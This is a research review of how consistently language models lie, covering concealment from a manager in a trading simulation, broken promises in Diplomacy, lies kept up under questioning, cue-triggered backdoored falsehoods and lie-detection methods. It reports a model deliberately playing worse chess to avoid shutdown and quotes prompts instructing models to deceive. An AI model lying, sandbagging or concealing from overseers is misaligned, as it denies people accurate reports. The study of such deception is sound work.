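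The explanation may not exist until the model writes it. In a similar test, Shkolnikov asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Once a sampled choice was in the conversation, the model favoured it in about 99% of later tests. This agrees with Shanahan and colleagues' account of twenty questions. A cover story could likewise vary between runs until the model's report names one, which would then constrain later answers.

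Agreement within a team is different from consistency across repeated runs. Onyame and colleagues' agents sometimes discussed Amy's question in private, settled on a story and then sent her matching accounts. Because the agents had read each other's messages, their answers were not independent samples. Another run might produce a different story that the whole team again shared.

### Changing the payoff and what the manager knows

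Shkolnikov's reconstruction removes most of the variation between runs. The script states that Alpha received the tip and whether it bought the shares, and the model then answers questions from Amy with yes or no. Shkolnikov reads the probability of each answer directly from the model and calculates

concealment preference = P(false answer) / (P(false answer) + P(true answer))

If the model could give only these two answers and the temperature were 1, this would equal the lie rate q for that question, so resampling would be unnecessary. Shkolnikov interprets only the differences between conditions, not the absolute levels, so the results are not comparable with Onyame and colleagues' rates.

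A single false answer can be an unlikely draw, which is one reason to measure probabilities. In a separate test, Shkolnikov asked the models simple questions about an equipment log without giving them a reason to lie. The sampling settings made a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the true answer was more probable.

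In the trading scenario, Shkolnikov varied what Amy already knew. In one version of the prompt, she had no information about the trade beyond Alpha's report, and in another she had already seen Sally's message. The report had no effect on profits in either version. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. A model that hid the tip only out of habit should not respond to what Amy knows, so this is some evidence that the chance to mislead her matters.

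The size of the effect depended heavily on how Amy phrased the question. When "no" was the false answer, as when she asked whether non-public information had reached Alpha, the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When "no" was the true answer, as when she asked whether the merger had been unknown to Alpha, it was 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

A shift towards the word "no" could explain part of this gap. Suppose Amy's ignorance increases concealment by c points and the tendency to say "no" by n points, whatever the question. For Gemma, c + n = 59 and c − n = 8, so c is 33.5 and n is 25.5. For Qwen, c is 13 and n is 12. By this rough calculation, the shift towards "no" accounts for nearly half of the effect on the first kind of question. Limits on how far a preference can rise or fall would distort these figures. Shkolnikov's follow-up experiment on Amy's beliefs was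 inconclusive.

Shkolnikov also varied how the model's report affected the profits. Under one rule, naming a non-public source forfeited them. Under another, failing to name one did, and under a third the report made no difference. If the model lies to protect the profits, it should lie less when lying forfeits them. Shkolnikov wrote 24 versions of the scenario with different names and phrasing, used five in the main experiment, and ran all 24 in a repeat of the payoff test. But the models did not answer control questions about the rules reliably enough for the test to show whether the payoff mattered.

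An exploratory comparison suggests that the models did not follow the incentive closely. Telling Gemma that its objective was to maximize returns increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits and by 3 points when concealment lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The models may partly have taken the objective as a cue to play the sort of character who hides things. The failed control questions also weaken this comparison.

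The prompt had a larger effect when it supplied the lie itself. Some prompts gave Alpha the objective of protecting its profits and a reason to conceal the tip. Others added a strategy of attributing the trade to public analysis and not mentioning the source, which raised concealment preference by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A simulation that gives the model a cover story is therefore closer to a test of instructed lying, and probably produces more frequent and more uniform lies than one that provides only the motive.

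### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate privately and then simultaneously submit orders for their armies and fleets. They often need each other's support to capture territory, but their promises aren't binding. Researchers can identify broken promises by comparing what players say with what they order, such as when Germany tells England it will move its fleet to Sweden and then orders it to Norway.

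*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's Cicero, which combines a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a separate planning program. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) organized 24 games between Cicero and human players, of which Cicero won 20. They used software to extract promised moves from the messages, and counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the final orders. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans. Humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to each other. Yet the human players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, and 7.1% of each other's.

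In a test on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments the software reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. At those rates, its 53 reports about Cicero's messages to humans would include about 27 real cases, and it would have missed about 11 more. The comparison between Cicero and humans therefore depends on the software making similar errors for both.

The method also misses lies that are not about a specific move. Human players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, but the software reported only 98 broken commitments across all the messages they sent. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero by agreeing to a general alliance, which the software could not check against any order.

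### Did Cicero lie or change its plan?

According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, researcher Mike Lewis wrote that Meta designed Cicero "to never intentionally backstab", but that it sometimes changed its mind. In a public question session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might not follow through on a discussion but did not intentionally lie.

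Cicero's design partly supports this defence. The planning program chooses an intended move, and the language model writes messages based on it. Cicero recalculates its intended move every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest one at the end of the turn. It could therefore make a promise that matches its current plan and still break it ten minutes later.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reject this defence in *AI Deception*. In one of Meta's games, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

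Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires a pattern of creating false beliefs, but it doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. The order of the messages is strong evidence of deception in this sense. It is weaker evidence that Cicero's promise contradicted its plan at the time, because Cicero could have changed its plan between the messages and then changed it back.

Bakhtin and colleagues tied Cicero's messages to the move it planned for itself in the current turn, but for later turns they used a model that imitated human players. Cicero could therefore make a promise about a later turn that sounded like a human ally's without having any plan to keep it.

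Some false statements had nothing to do with moves, so a change of plan can't explain them. When a player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute outage, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This may have been an imitation of human chat, since the planning program dealt only with moves. Other false statements were probably mistakes. Meta (2022) acknowledged that Cicero sometimes contradicted itself despite software filters meant to prevent it, and raters judged about 93% of the language model's messages consistent with the planned moves.

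Both sides could compare each promise with Cicero's intention when it sent the message, instead of relying on the final orders alone. This would show which promises were false from the start and which Cicero later abandoned. Wongkamjan and colleagues count both as deception, because a player who changes plans without saying so still leaves the ally with a false belief. But the difference matters for measuring how stable lies are, because a model that abandons honest promises may have an unstable plan and no lie to repeat.

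*When Agents Lie* (2026) makes this comparison for general language models in simpler repeated games. It records each model's private plan before the model makes a promise. The rate of broken promises ranged from near zero to almost 100% depending on the game. In a game where each player chooses whether to order an expensive meal, a Llama model broke 98.4% of its promises and a GPT model 96.7%. In more than 90% of these models' broken promises in that game, the private plan already described the betrayal. Announcing a different plan from the one just written is closer to lying than giving orders that differ from an earlier promise.

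### Language models and replayed moments

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the full game without special training. They tracked promises by four models over eight games each. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. These rates are much higher than Cicero's, partly because they are shares of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues' rate for Cicero is a share of all messages, many of which contained no promise.

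Not all of these broken promises were lies. The models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Supporting another unit requires a correctly written order, and Duffy and colleagues found that models often got such orders wrong. Staying neutral usually requires no order. Two language models identified the promises and judged whether the player had kept them, and repeated judgments of 50 messages agreed only moderately.

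*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis, where each model announced an action before choosing one. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. As in Diplomacy, a mismatch between announcement and action could be a lie or a change of plan.

None of these rates measures whether a model would act the same way if it faced the same situation twice. Testing that would require replaying a game from a saved position, because a new game produces different situations. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and each one could change the next. If France promises Germany peace in one game and then attacks, there may be no comparable promise in the next game, because Germany may already be an enemy. Kimi K2 broke a similar share of its promises from game to game, but they could have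 been different promises to different players.

Duffy and colleagues' software can replay a single phase of a game, and in some experiments they replayed one 30 to 120 times. In one experiment, every other power was hostile to Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over by an assigned method. One method was lying, which they tested 20 times with each model in that role. Lies improved another power's attitude in 11% of cases, while a fake administrator's command did so in 31%.

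The lying runs sample instructed lies repeatedly from the same starting position, as measuring H_L requires. Turkey's first messages would be the cleanest data, because its later ones respond to replies that differ between runs. But Duffy and colleagues reported only how the other powers reacted, not whether Turkey told them the same lies each time.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) fixes a single moment in another way, using a scripted transcript that puts the model in the sixth round of a game based on Secret Hitler, as the secret leader of the fascists. The other players demand to know its side, and it can either admit the truth and probably lose, or claim to be a liberal. Repeating this prompt would give a clean estimate of q, but the central lie can hardly vary, as with Amy's question.

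No study found up to December 2026 reports how much the content of lies varies across replays of the trading simulation or a Diplomacy position. Onyame and colleagues ran each combination 100 times, so grouping the deceptive reports to Amy by the stated reason for the trade would give a first estimate. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of replaying one Diplomacy phase 120 times at less than $10, though frontier models cost more.

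## How long does a lie hold under further questions?

In the trading simulation, the agents nearly always kept hiding the tip when their manager asked about it. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, in which a model had to give a false answer, work on something unrelated, and then give a second answer consistent with the first.

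### Lying twice about the same thing

The researchers used 200 trivia questions, 200 translation tasks and 200 arithmetic problems. Each model first answered all 600 without any instruction to deceive, and the researchers kept only the items it got right, between 543 and 583 depending on the model.

They then told the model to answer misleadingly, to keep track of its false claims, and to "maintain the users' false belief by being a skillful deceiver". This instruction appeared in either the system prompt or the user's first message. Whenever the model's first answer was false, they gave it an unrelated task, on which it could write up to 1,000 tokens, and then returned to the original subject.

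For trivia, the second question was a rewording of the first. For translation and arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a new question that built on the false answer. In an invented example, a model that claimed 20 plus 15 is 45 might be asked which number it added to 20. The true answer is 15, but the answer consistent with the lie is 25. Claude also judged whether the second answer was false and, if so, whether it was consistent with the first. The researchers checked these judgments by hand.

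| Model | Place of instruction | First answer false | Second answer also false | Second lie fits the first | Items with two fitting lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | System prompt | 70.5% | 91.1% | 75.4% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 53.0% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | User's message | 41.9% | 81.1% | 87.4% | 30% |
| o1-preview | User's message | 31.2% | 46.6% | 60.2% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | System prompt | 79.8% | 7.3% | 47.1% | 3% |
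| Gemini 1.5 Pro | User's message | 93.8% | 7.2% | 59.0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | System prompt | 98.2% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | User's message | 98.9% | 8.0% | 50.0% | 4% |

The fourth column covers only items with a false first answer, and the fifth only items with two false answers.

When the instruction was in the system prompt, OpenAI's o1 lied on 383 of 543 items. It lied again on 349 of those, and the second lie was consistent with the first on 263. When the instruction came from the user, o1 refused every time. GPT-4o lied on fewer items, but it followed a first lie with a consistent second one about as often as o1 did. It did so 64% of the time when the instruction was in the system prompt and 71% when it was in the user's message, compared with 69% for o1. So o1 told more consistent second lies mainly because it told more first lies.

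Llama and Gemini obeyed the instruction most readily but then mostly told the truth. Some of their few repeated lies may have been mistakes, since Llama got about 8% of the 600 items wrong without being told to deceive. Vaugrante and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet but left it out of the results because it either refused or revealed the deception. In one reply, it said it would claim a wrong sum and then gave the right one.

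The experiment instructs the model to stay consistent, so it measures how well a model can keep up a lie on request. Incentivized lies come with no such instruction, although the reason for lying may remain in the model's context. The experiment also includes only one further question and uses models from 2024. No study found up to December 2026 repeats it with newer models or follows individual lies through a longer series of questions.

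### Why a second answer is not a second sample

Llama abandoned more than nine in ten of its lies after a single further question in the same conversation. Resampling at temperature 0, the setting used for most models in this experiment, would still make those lies look almost perfectly stable, because the same prompt nearly always produces the same reply.

The comparison is less clear for o1, which had no temperature setting. It lied on 71% of items overall. If the researchers had rerun only the items on which it had just lied, it would have lied again between 71% and 100% of the time, depending on how much its lie rate varied from item to item. Its 91% rate in conversation falls within that range, so the conversation may have had no effect on how firmly it held to its lies.

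*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. Its "interrogation" setting pools ten separate answers to a question and counts the model as lying about a fact if more answers contradict the fact than state it correctly. The model never sees its other answers, so despite its name, this setting tests resampling rather than further questioning.

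A model's earlier lie is part of the conversation it continues, which can lead it to stick with the lie, just as Shkolnikov's models mostly kept to an option once it was in the conversation. But as the conversation grows, the instruction to lie gets further back and newer text competes with it. In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, the newer text included a line telling the model to solve the task and mark its final answer, which a model could take as a request for the right answer. The same line accompanied the first question without making Llama honest, so it could explain the change only if the instruction to deceive had weakened by then.

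Vaugrante and colleagues suggest another explanation. To continue a lie, a model has to recall that it should deceive and also work out what its earlier answer implies, and models are often unreliable at combining such steps without writing them out. This could explain second lies that don't fit the first. It doesn't explain as well why a model would go back to the truth on a reworded trivia question, where it only had to repeat its earlier answer.

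Two further conditions would help separate these explanations. Asking the second question without the unrelated task in between would show how much the interruption matters. Asking it in a new conversation, with the instruction but without the first lie, would show how much the earlier answer matters.

The second of these conditions is also needed to interpret how often the lies fit. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, 80% of the lies were Sydney, 15% Melbourne and 5% Perth. Two independent lies would then match 66.5% of the time (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²), even if the model had no access to its first answer. A high rate of matching lies on reworded trivia could therefore arise because the model usually gives the same wrong answer. The arithmetic and translation questions contained the false answer, so a model might sometimes have given a reply that fit the lie just by accepting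 the question's premise.

An earlier lie can keep later answers consistent only on details the model has already written, so its answers about other details may still contradict each other. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) sets up a test of this kind, in which one model secretly picks one of ten numbers or one of ten objects and has to stick to that choice while another model asks it yes-or-no questions.

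### How small losses add up

A lie that usually survives one question may still be unlikely to survive several. If a model keeps up a lie with probability s at each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance that the lie lasts n turns is sⁿ. If s is 90%, 59% of lies remain after five turns, 48% after seven, and 35% after ten.

The same formula predicts that 63% of o1's lies would last five turns if any false answer counted as maintaining the lie. If each answer also had to be consistent with the earlier ones, 69% of the remaining lies would survive each turn, and only 15% of the original lies would last all five. Both estimates extrapolate from a single follow-up question and assume that every lie is equally likely to break at every turn.

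But some lies are probably firmer than others. Suppose that 80% of a model's lies never break, while the other 20% have an even chance of breaking at each turn. The average survival rate at the first question is again 90%, but it rises at later questions as the weak lies break and the firm ones remain. The rate could also fall if the questions get harder or the instruction loses influence, for example from 90% at the first turn to 80% at the second, and so on down to 50% at the fifth.

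| Further questions | 90% survive every turn | 80% firm lies, 20% weak ones | Survival rate falls by 10 points a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 81% | 15% |

All three models of the process give the same result after one question, and Vaugrante and colleagues tested no further. If each lie has its own fixed survival rate s, the simple formula gives a lower limit, because the average of sⁿ is never less than the nth power of the average s. If survival rates change during the conversation, the formula can be too high or too low.

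A longer experiment could record the share of remaining lies that survive each turn. If that share rose, the weak lies might have dropped out, or every lie might have become firmer as the model repeated it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by saving each conversation just before the first follow-up question and asking that question ten times from the saved point. If some lies were firm and others weak, the model would always lie again in some conversations and often stop lying in others. If all lies were equally firm at that point, the results would differ between conversations only by chance.

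Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, use a similar technique in the game of twenty questions. They copy a conversation into parallel branches and count the model as deceptive if it denies its chosen object in every branch. This combines the two tests, because the earlier answers stay in the context while the experimenter draws several continuations. Comparing the branches shows that no object fits all the denials, which one conversation might never reveal.

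Some evidence suggests that conversations change models unevenly over time. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, then asked for their positions again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate, compared with 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the other model used persuasion techniques, most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds, while changes in the models' choices of action kept accumulating. The study tested opinions rather than lies, but if questioning affects lies in a similar way, models would abandon many of them early and maintain the rest for longer than the simple formula predicts.

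Geng and colleagues' results also raise a problem for long tests of lying. After defending a false claim for ten rounds, a model might give the false answer to a neutral question as well. By the usual test, it would then no longer clearly be lying, though its answers would look just as steady. Repeating the neutral question at the end, with the conversation still in the context, would help to detect this change, but a false answer would be ambiguous because the model might still be playing a role.

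Telling many lies over a long interaction is also different from keeping up a single lie. In *LH-Deception* (2025), models that took longer over a series of tasks deceived their simulated supervisor more often, with a correlation of 0.72 across models. The paper attributes the longer interactions mainly to weaker models needing more attempts, which gave them more occasions to deceive. *When Agents Lie* follows models through ten rounds of a game, but each round brings a new announcement that the model can break, so a model could deceive in all ten rounds without having to defend an old lie.

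### Questions that keep the pressure on

A follow-up question can leave the reason for lying in place, as MASK's doubling-down prompts do. These make up 55 of the 500 prompts (11%) in Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private part of the benchmark.

Across the models that Ren and colleagues tested, no type of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. An earlier falsehood in the conversation therefore seems to have been neither an unusually strong nor an unusually weak reason to lie again. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers had selected prompts that produced lies. It also does not show what share of lies survive further questions. Measuring that would require letting the models tell their own first lies and then counting how many they kept up.

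Newer models lie less often on the benchmark, which leaves fewer lies to test with further questions. According to Scale Labs, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning avoided lying on about 95% of the private prompts. If it lied at the same rate on the 55 doubling-down prompts, it would lie on fewer than three of them. A study of how long such a model's lies last would need many more prompts, or prompts that get it to lie more often.

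Hopkins and colleagues, who did use newer models, included the challenge "Are you sure?" in their procedure for collecting lies. They report how often models lied, but not how often the lies survived the challenge. In one example, a model playing a chess program learned that it would be shut down and deleted if its rating rose above a limit, and it chose the worse of two moves. When asked whether this was the best it could do and told to reconsider, it chose the same move again. Without the threat, the model chose the better move and also stuck to it.

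Models sometimes give up true answers too. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise starts from correct answers and tries to make reasoning models change them. If a model drops 40% of its lies when challenged but also drops 35% of its true answers, most of its apparent honesty is a general tendency to back down. A test of whether lies persist therefore needs to challenge the same model's true answers in the same way.

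Evaluations of scheming (covert pursuit of a goal) in late 2024 included follow-up interviews that questioned models about misconduct they had already committed. In the 2023 project behind "Tall Tales", Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained models on wrongly marked answers, then asked them "Are you sure?" when they gave false answers. Larger models reaffirmed their falsehoods more often, while small ones answered more or less at random.

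Some questions seem to change what a liar can gain by lying while leaving it in its role. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) describes a model playing a kidnapper who has invented a man called Abel to take the blame. When the detective bluffs that the police can track Abel's GPS, the suspect panics, confesses and admits making Abel up. In another exchange, the detective pretends to be the suspect's lawyer. When he mentions non-existent footage and advises a confession, the suspect starts to remember the crime.

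The paper's explanation is that the model accepts whatever the player says as fact. That fits both exchanges, but the lies may also have failed because a suspect who believes in the evidence has less to gain from denial, or because cornered suspects often confess in detective stories. These are single transcripts, so they don't show how often bluffing works. They do suggest that a lie could hold through a dozen repetitions of the same question but fail after one question that includes a new claim.

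A liar under questioning can also stop answering without admitting anything. *RogueAI* (2026) analysed 2,269 replies from 415 sessions in which people questioned a model that was either truthful or deceptive. The deceptive model gave shorter answers, hedged in 30% of its replies (against 17% for the truthful one), and asked the questioner questions three times as often. If an experimenter counts only lies and true answers, classing such replies as true would make lies seem weaker than they are, while classing them as lies would hide that the model had stopped defending its claim.

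Half of the lying prompts that Cooney and colleagues wrote tell the model to keep up its lie when challenged, for instance by denying that it deceived anyone. These prompts make the task harder for detectors that rely on follow-up questions. Like Vaugrante and colleagues' instruction, they also make the second lie an instructed one, whatever led to the first.

### Questions that lift the pressure

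Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after each reply to a pressure prompt, whether the reply had been honest. The message with this question was meant to remove the model's reason to lie, for example by telling it to leave its persona. With evasive replies left out, the model's reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

The 83.6% figure has to be compared with the score a model would get by disowning every answer. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the prompts and was explicitly honest on 21.8%, so lies made up about 67% of the replies in the comparison. A model that disowned every answer would therefore have matched the labels about 67% of the time without any insight into what it had done. GPT-4o's higher score still implies that it admitted most of its lies. If it vouched for all of its honest answers, it must have admitted about 76% of the lies. If it wrongly disowned some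 honest answers, it must have admitted more.

GPT-4o also kept lying in 73 to 81% of cases in Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, where the instruction to deceive still applied. The two studies used different lies, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But they are consistent with the idea that a model can stop maintaining a lie once the instruction or incentive to lie is gone, even if it would otherwise have kept it up.

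Some disagreements with the labels may not have been false reports, because MASK checks only one claim in each reply. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a model answering for a church with a rodent problem did not lie about whether the staff knew, but it invented other details, including that the church was working with a pest control company. If a model later said that such a reply was dishonest, it would be right, but the comparison would count its report as an error. Ren and colleagues note that GPT-4o may also have defended some lies because it was still in character.

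How a question addresses the model seems to affect whether the model drops its role. Hopkins and colleagues found that models were better at identifying lies when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?". In the chat format, models sometimes doubled down on the lie. The researchers suggest that a model may stay in character when the question is about itself, and that asking in the third person avoids this. If so, some denials in reply to "Did you lie?" continue the original lie, and a test that uses this question keeps part of the pressure it is meant to remove.

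Models can sometimes also recognize falsehoods that come from their training. Casademunt and colleagues asked censored Qwen3 models to classify their own answers on forbidden subjects as true or false, and the models did this nearly as well as an uncensored model. The censored models therefore had usable information about which answers were false, even though they kept giving them.

The pressure to lie is harder to remove when it doesn't come from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues made models with hidden habits by first using a system prompt to describe the habit and how to respond to direct questions about it. They collected the resulting replies, removed the prompt, and trained the model on what remained. Conversations with the finished models therefore contain no instruction that could fade over several turns or that a tester could cancel. A neutral question would end many prompted lies,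 but it leads their model that assumes its user is female to deny that assumption.

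## Does asking something different reveal what asking again does not?

If a model tells the same lie in every sample, the lie looks as consistent as a truthful answer. Asking a different question might distinguish the two. C³ rewords the original question, and MASK repeats it without the pressure to lie. A tester can also leave the suspected lie in the conversation and ask the model how likely that answer is to be true, whether it lied, or an unrelated question.

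### How likely is the answer to be true?

*Confidently Deceptive* tested three open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7-Flash. After answering, each model rated the chance that its answer was factually correct, which the paper calls belief. It also rated how confidently it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it was true, which is called commitment. Both ratings had ten categories, which the researchers converted to scores from 0.05 to 0.95. An average belief of 0.05 therefore means the model rated every answer "almost certainly incorrect".

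The two rating questions stayed the same under five system prompts.

| Prompt | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An answer |
| Persuasive | The answer the model believes is correct, delivered persuasively |
| Plain falsehood | An incorrect answer, stated plainly |
| Credible falsehood | An incorrect answer that appears honest |
| Inflated falsehood | An incorrect answer that appears honest, with maximum certainty |

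The researchers used 100 two-option ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios with a motive to deceive from DeceptionBench, and 334 items from MASK. GPT-5 Nano classified each reply as an attempt to mislead or not, based on the reply and the tested model's reasoning. Its labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, but it agreed with three other AI judges on only 70 to 82% of a sample of 600 replies.

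When a prompt asked for a falsehood and the model deceived, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12 for every model and benchmark. Commitment was higher, at 0.21 to 0.52 under the plain and credible prompts. Demanding maximum certainty raised commitment in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For example, Qwen's commitment on ThoughtCrime rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

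The prompt also told the models to report the highest confidence category they could justify, which explains part of that rise. The models could have raised both ratings but raised only commitment, perhaps because the reply format labelled commitment "Confidence" and the other rating "Truth Confidence".

When annotators compared pairs of deceptive replies to the same prompt, they found the one with higher commitment more likely to influence them in 37 of 47 cases. The researchers never challenged the models to see whether they would defend their answers, so commitment does not measure persistence.

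### Rating the answer in a fresh context

A model told to answer incorrectly might rate its answer as incorrect only because of that instruction. To check this, the researchers showed each model its own answer in a new conversation that included the original question but not the system prompt or the earlier ratings.

On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS still gave their deceptive answers an average belief of 0.05 and put at least 97% of them in the lowest category. GLM's belief rose from about 0.09 to between 0.17 and 0.25. On the other two benchmarks, belief in instructed lies was mostly somewhat higher than before but stayed between 0.07 and 0.27.

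The instruction to lie did affect some ratings. Under the falsehood prompts, Qwen also wrote replies that GPT-5 Nano did not classify as deceptive, such as refusals and answers openly presented as wrong. Across groups of these replies, the average belief rating ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 with the instruction in place and from 0.47 to 0.94 without it. A low rating given under an instruction to lie is therefore weaker evidence than a low rating given in a new conversation.

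GLM's assessment of its own answers also depended on the format of the question. In a new conversation, the researchers asked it whether its answer was correct and read the probabilities of the replies "true" and "false". For the answers labelled deceptive, it gave "true" an average probability of 0.57 to 0.89, although it had placed many of the same answers in low categories when it rated them in words.

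An instructed lie can therefore disappear when its prompt is removed, while the model continues to rate the false answer low. This stability differs from the kind resampling measures. The study took one reply per item under each prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model would repeat the same lie.

Some of the answers are also hard to rate as true or false. One ThoughtCrime dilemma is about which of two patients a doctor should treat first, and if a model rates its choice as incorrect, the rating may reflect a moral judgment. In a DeceptionBench scenario, Qwen proposed a way to advertise counterfeit goods and rated its advice "almost certainly incorrect", though a marketing plan is neither true nor false.

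### When the prompt does not ask for a falsehood

The neutral and persuasive prompts produced almost no deception on ThoughtCrime. GPT-5 Nano judged about half of Qwen's and GLM's replies deceptive on DeceptionBench, and between a fifth and just over a quarter on MASK. The table gives the AUROC for using low values of each measure to distinguish the replies judged deceptive from the rest.

| Model and benchmark | Belief | Commitment | Average token probability |
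|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.68 | 0.54 | Not available |

Belief was the best of the three measures for Qwen and GLM. The GPT-OSS figures are less certain because they rest on only 24 to 33 deceptive replies per benchmark. In a separate test on MASK, belief averaged 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1's deceptive replies and 0.84 for its other replies.

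These scenarios are much closer to incentivized lying than the falsehood prompts are, but some still ask for deception. The counterfeit seller, for example, has to explain how to convince customers that the goods are authentic. The ratings could also reflect honest doubt, since a model that is only guessing should rate its answer low too. A better test of lie detection would compare lies with honest wrong answers.

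The reported AUROCs reach 0.99 when all five prompts are combined. That figure is high partly because belief easily separates replies to prompts that demanded a falsehood from replies to prompts that didn't, so the results in the table are a better guide to incentivized lies.

### Uncertainty in the wording

The same study measured the average entropy of the model's choice at each token over the whole reply, including the reasoning. Ordering a model to lie affected this average differently from model to model. The table shows the change from the neutral prompt on ThoughtCrime, in nats per token.

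| Model | Plain falsehood | Credible falsehood | Inflated falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| GLM | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.08 |

GPT-OSS also became less certain of its words on the other two benchmarks when told to lie, while GLM changed little. Neither a rise nor a fall in certainty is a general sign of lying, so a tester who learned from GPT-OSS that lying models are less certain would get the wrong answer for Qwen on ThoughtCrime.

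ThoughtCrime also shows that token entropy reveals little about the content of a lie. Each dilemma has two options, so a model told to choose the wrong one has only one wrong choice, and H_L is 0. Qwen's token entropy was still about 1 nat under the falsehood prompts, because the model could word its reasoning and defence of that choice in many ways.

### False answers that a model rates as true

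The belief question worked less well on some models that other researchers had trained to give false answers in response to a cue. These models tended to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly when the message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp, and answered correctly otherwise. *Confidently Deceptive* examined twelve combinations of model and cue and kept the six that behaved as intended and gave usable ratings.

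Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the female-name cue, got 97% of questions right without the cue and 6% right with it. Its average belief rating was 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones, so the rating was almost useless for telling them apart. With the same cue, Gemma-3-27B gave its false answers a belief rating of 0.84. In the other four combinations of model and cue, belief ratings for false answers were only 0.45 to 0.60, and the ratings separated false from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85.

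The researchers conclude that the models with high ratings behave as if they believe the false answers. If so, these answers are not lies in the ordinary sense, even though the same model would probably answer correctly without the cue. But the cue was still in the prompt when the model gave its rating, so it may have changed the rating as well as the answer. Asking for the rating in a new conversation without the cue, as the researchers did for instructed lies, would help show whether the high ratings reflect belief or the cue's influence on the rating.

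Qwen2.5-72B's answers depend on the cue, so repeated samples would mostly agree on the false answer when the cue is present and on the true answer when it is absent.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the lie

*How to Catch an AI Liar* uses less direct questions. After a suspected lie, the tester asks 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each one so that the answers don't affect each other. Some are about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Some are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and others are ambiguous or make no sense. A simple classifier then uses the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the model lied.

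The classifier was trained on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on subjects left out of the training data and 0.76 on lies told in role-play, where a salesperson or a witness had a reason to deceive. When models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, it was only 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, but using the probabilities of yes and no instead of the answers themselves raised this to 0.74.

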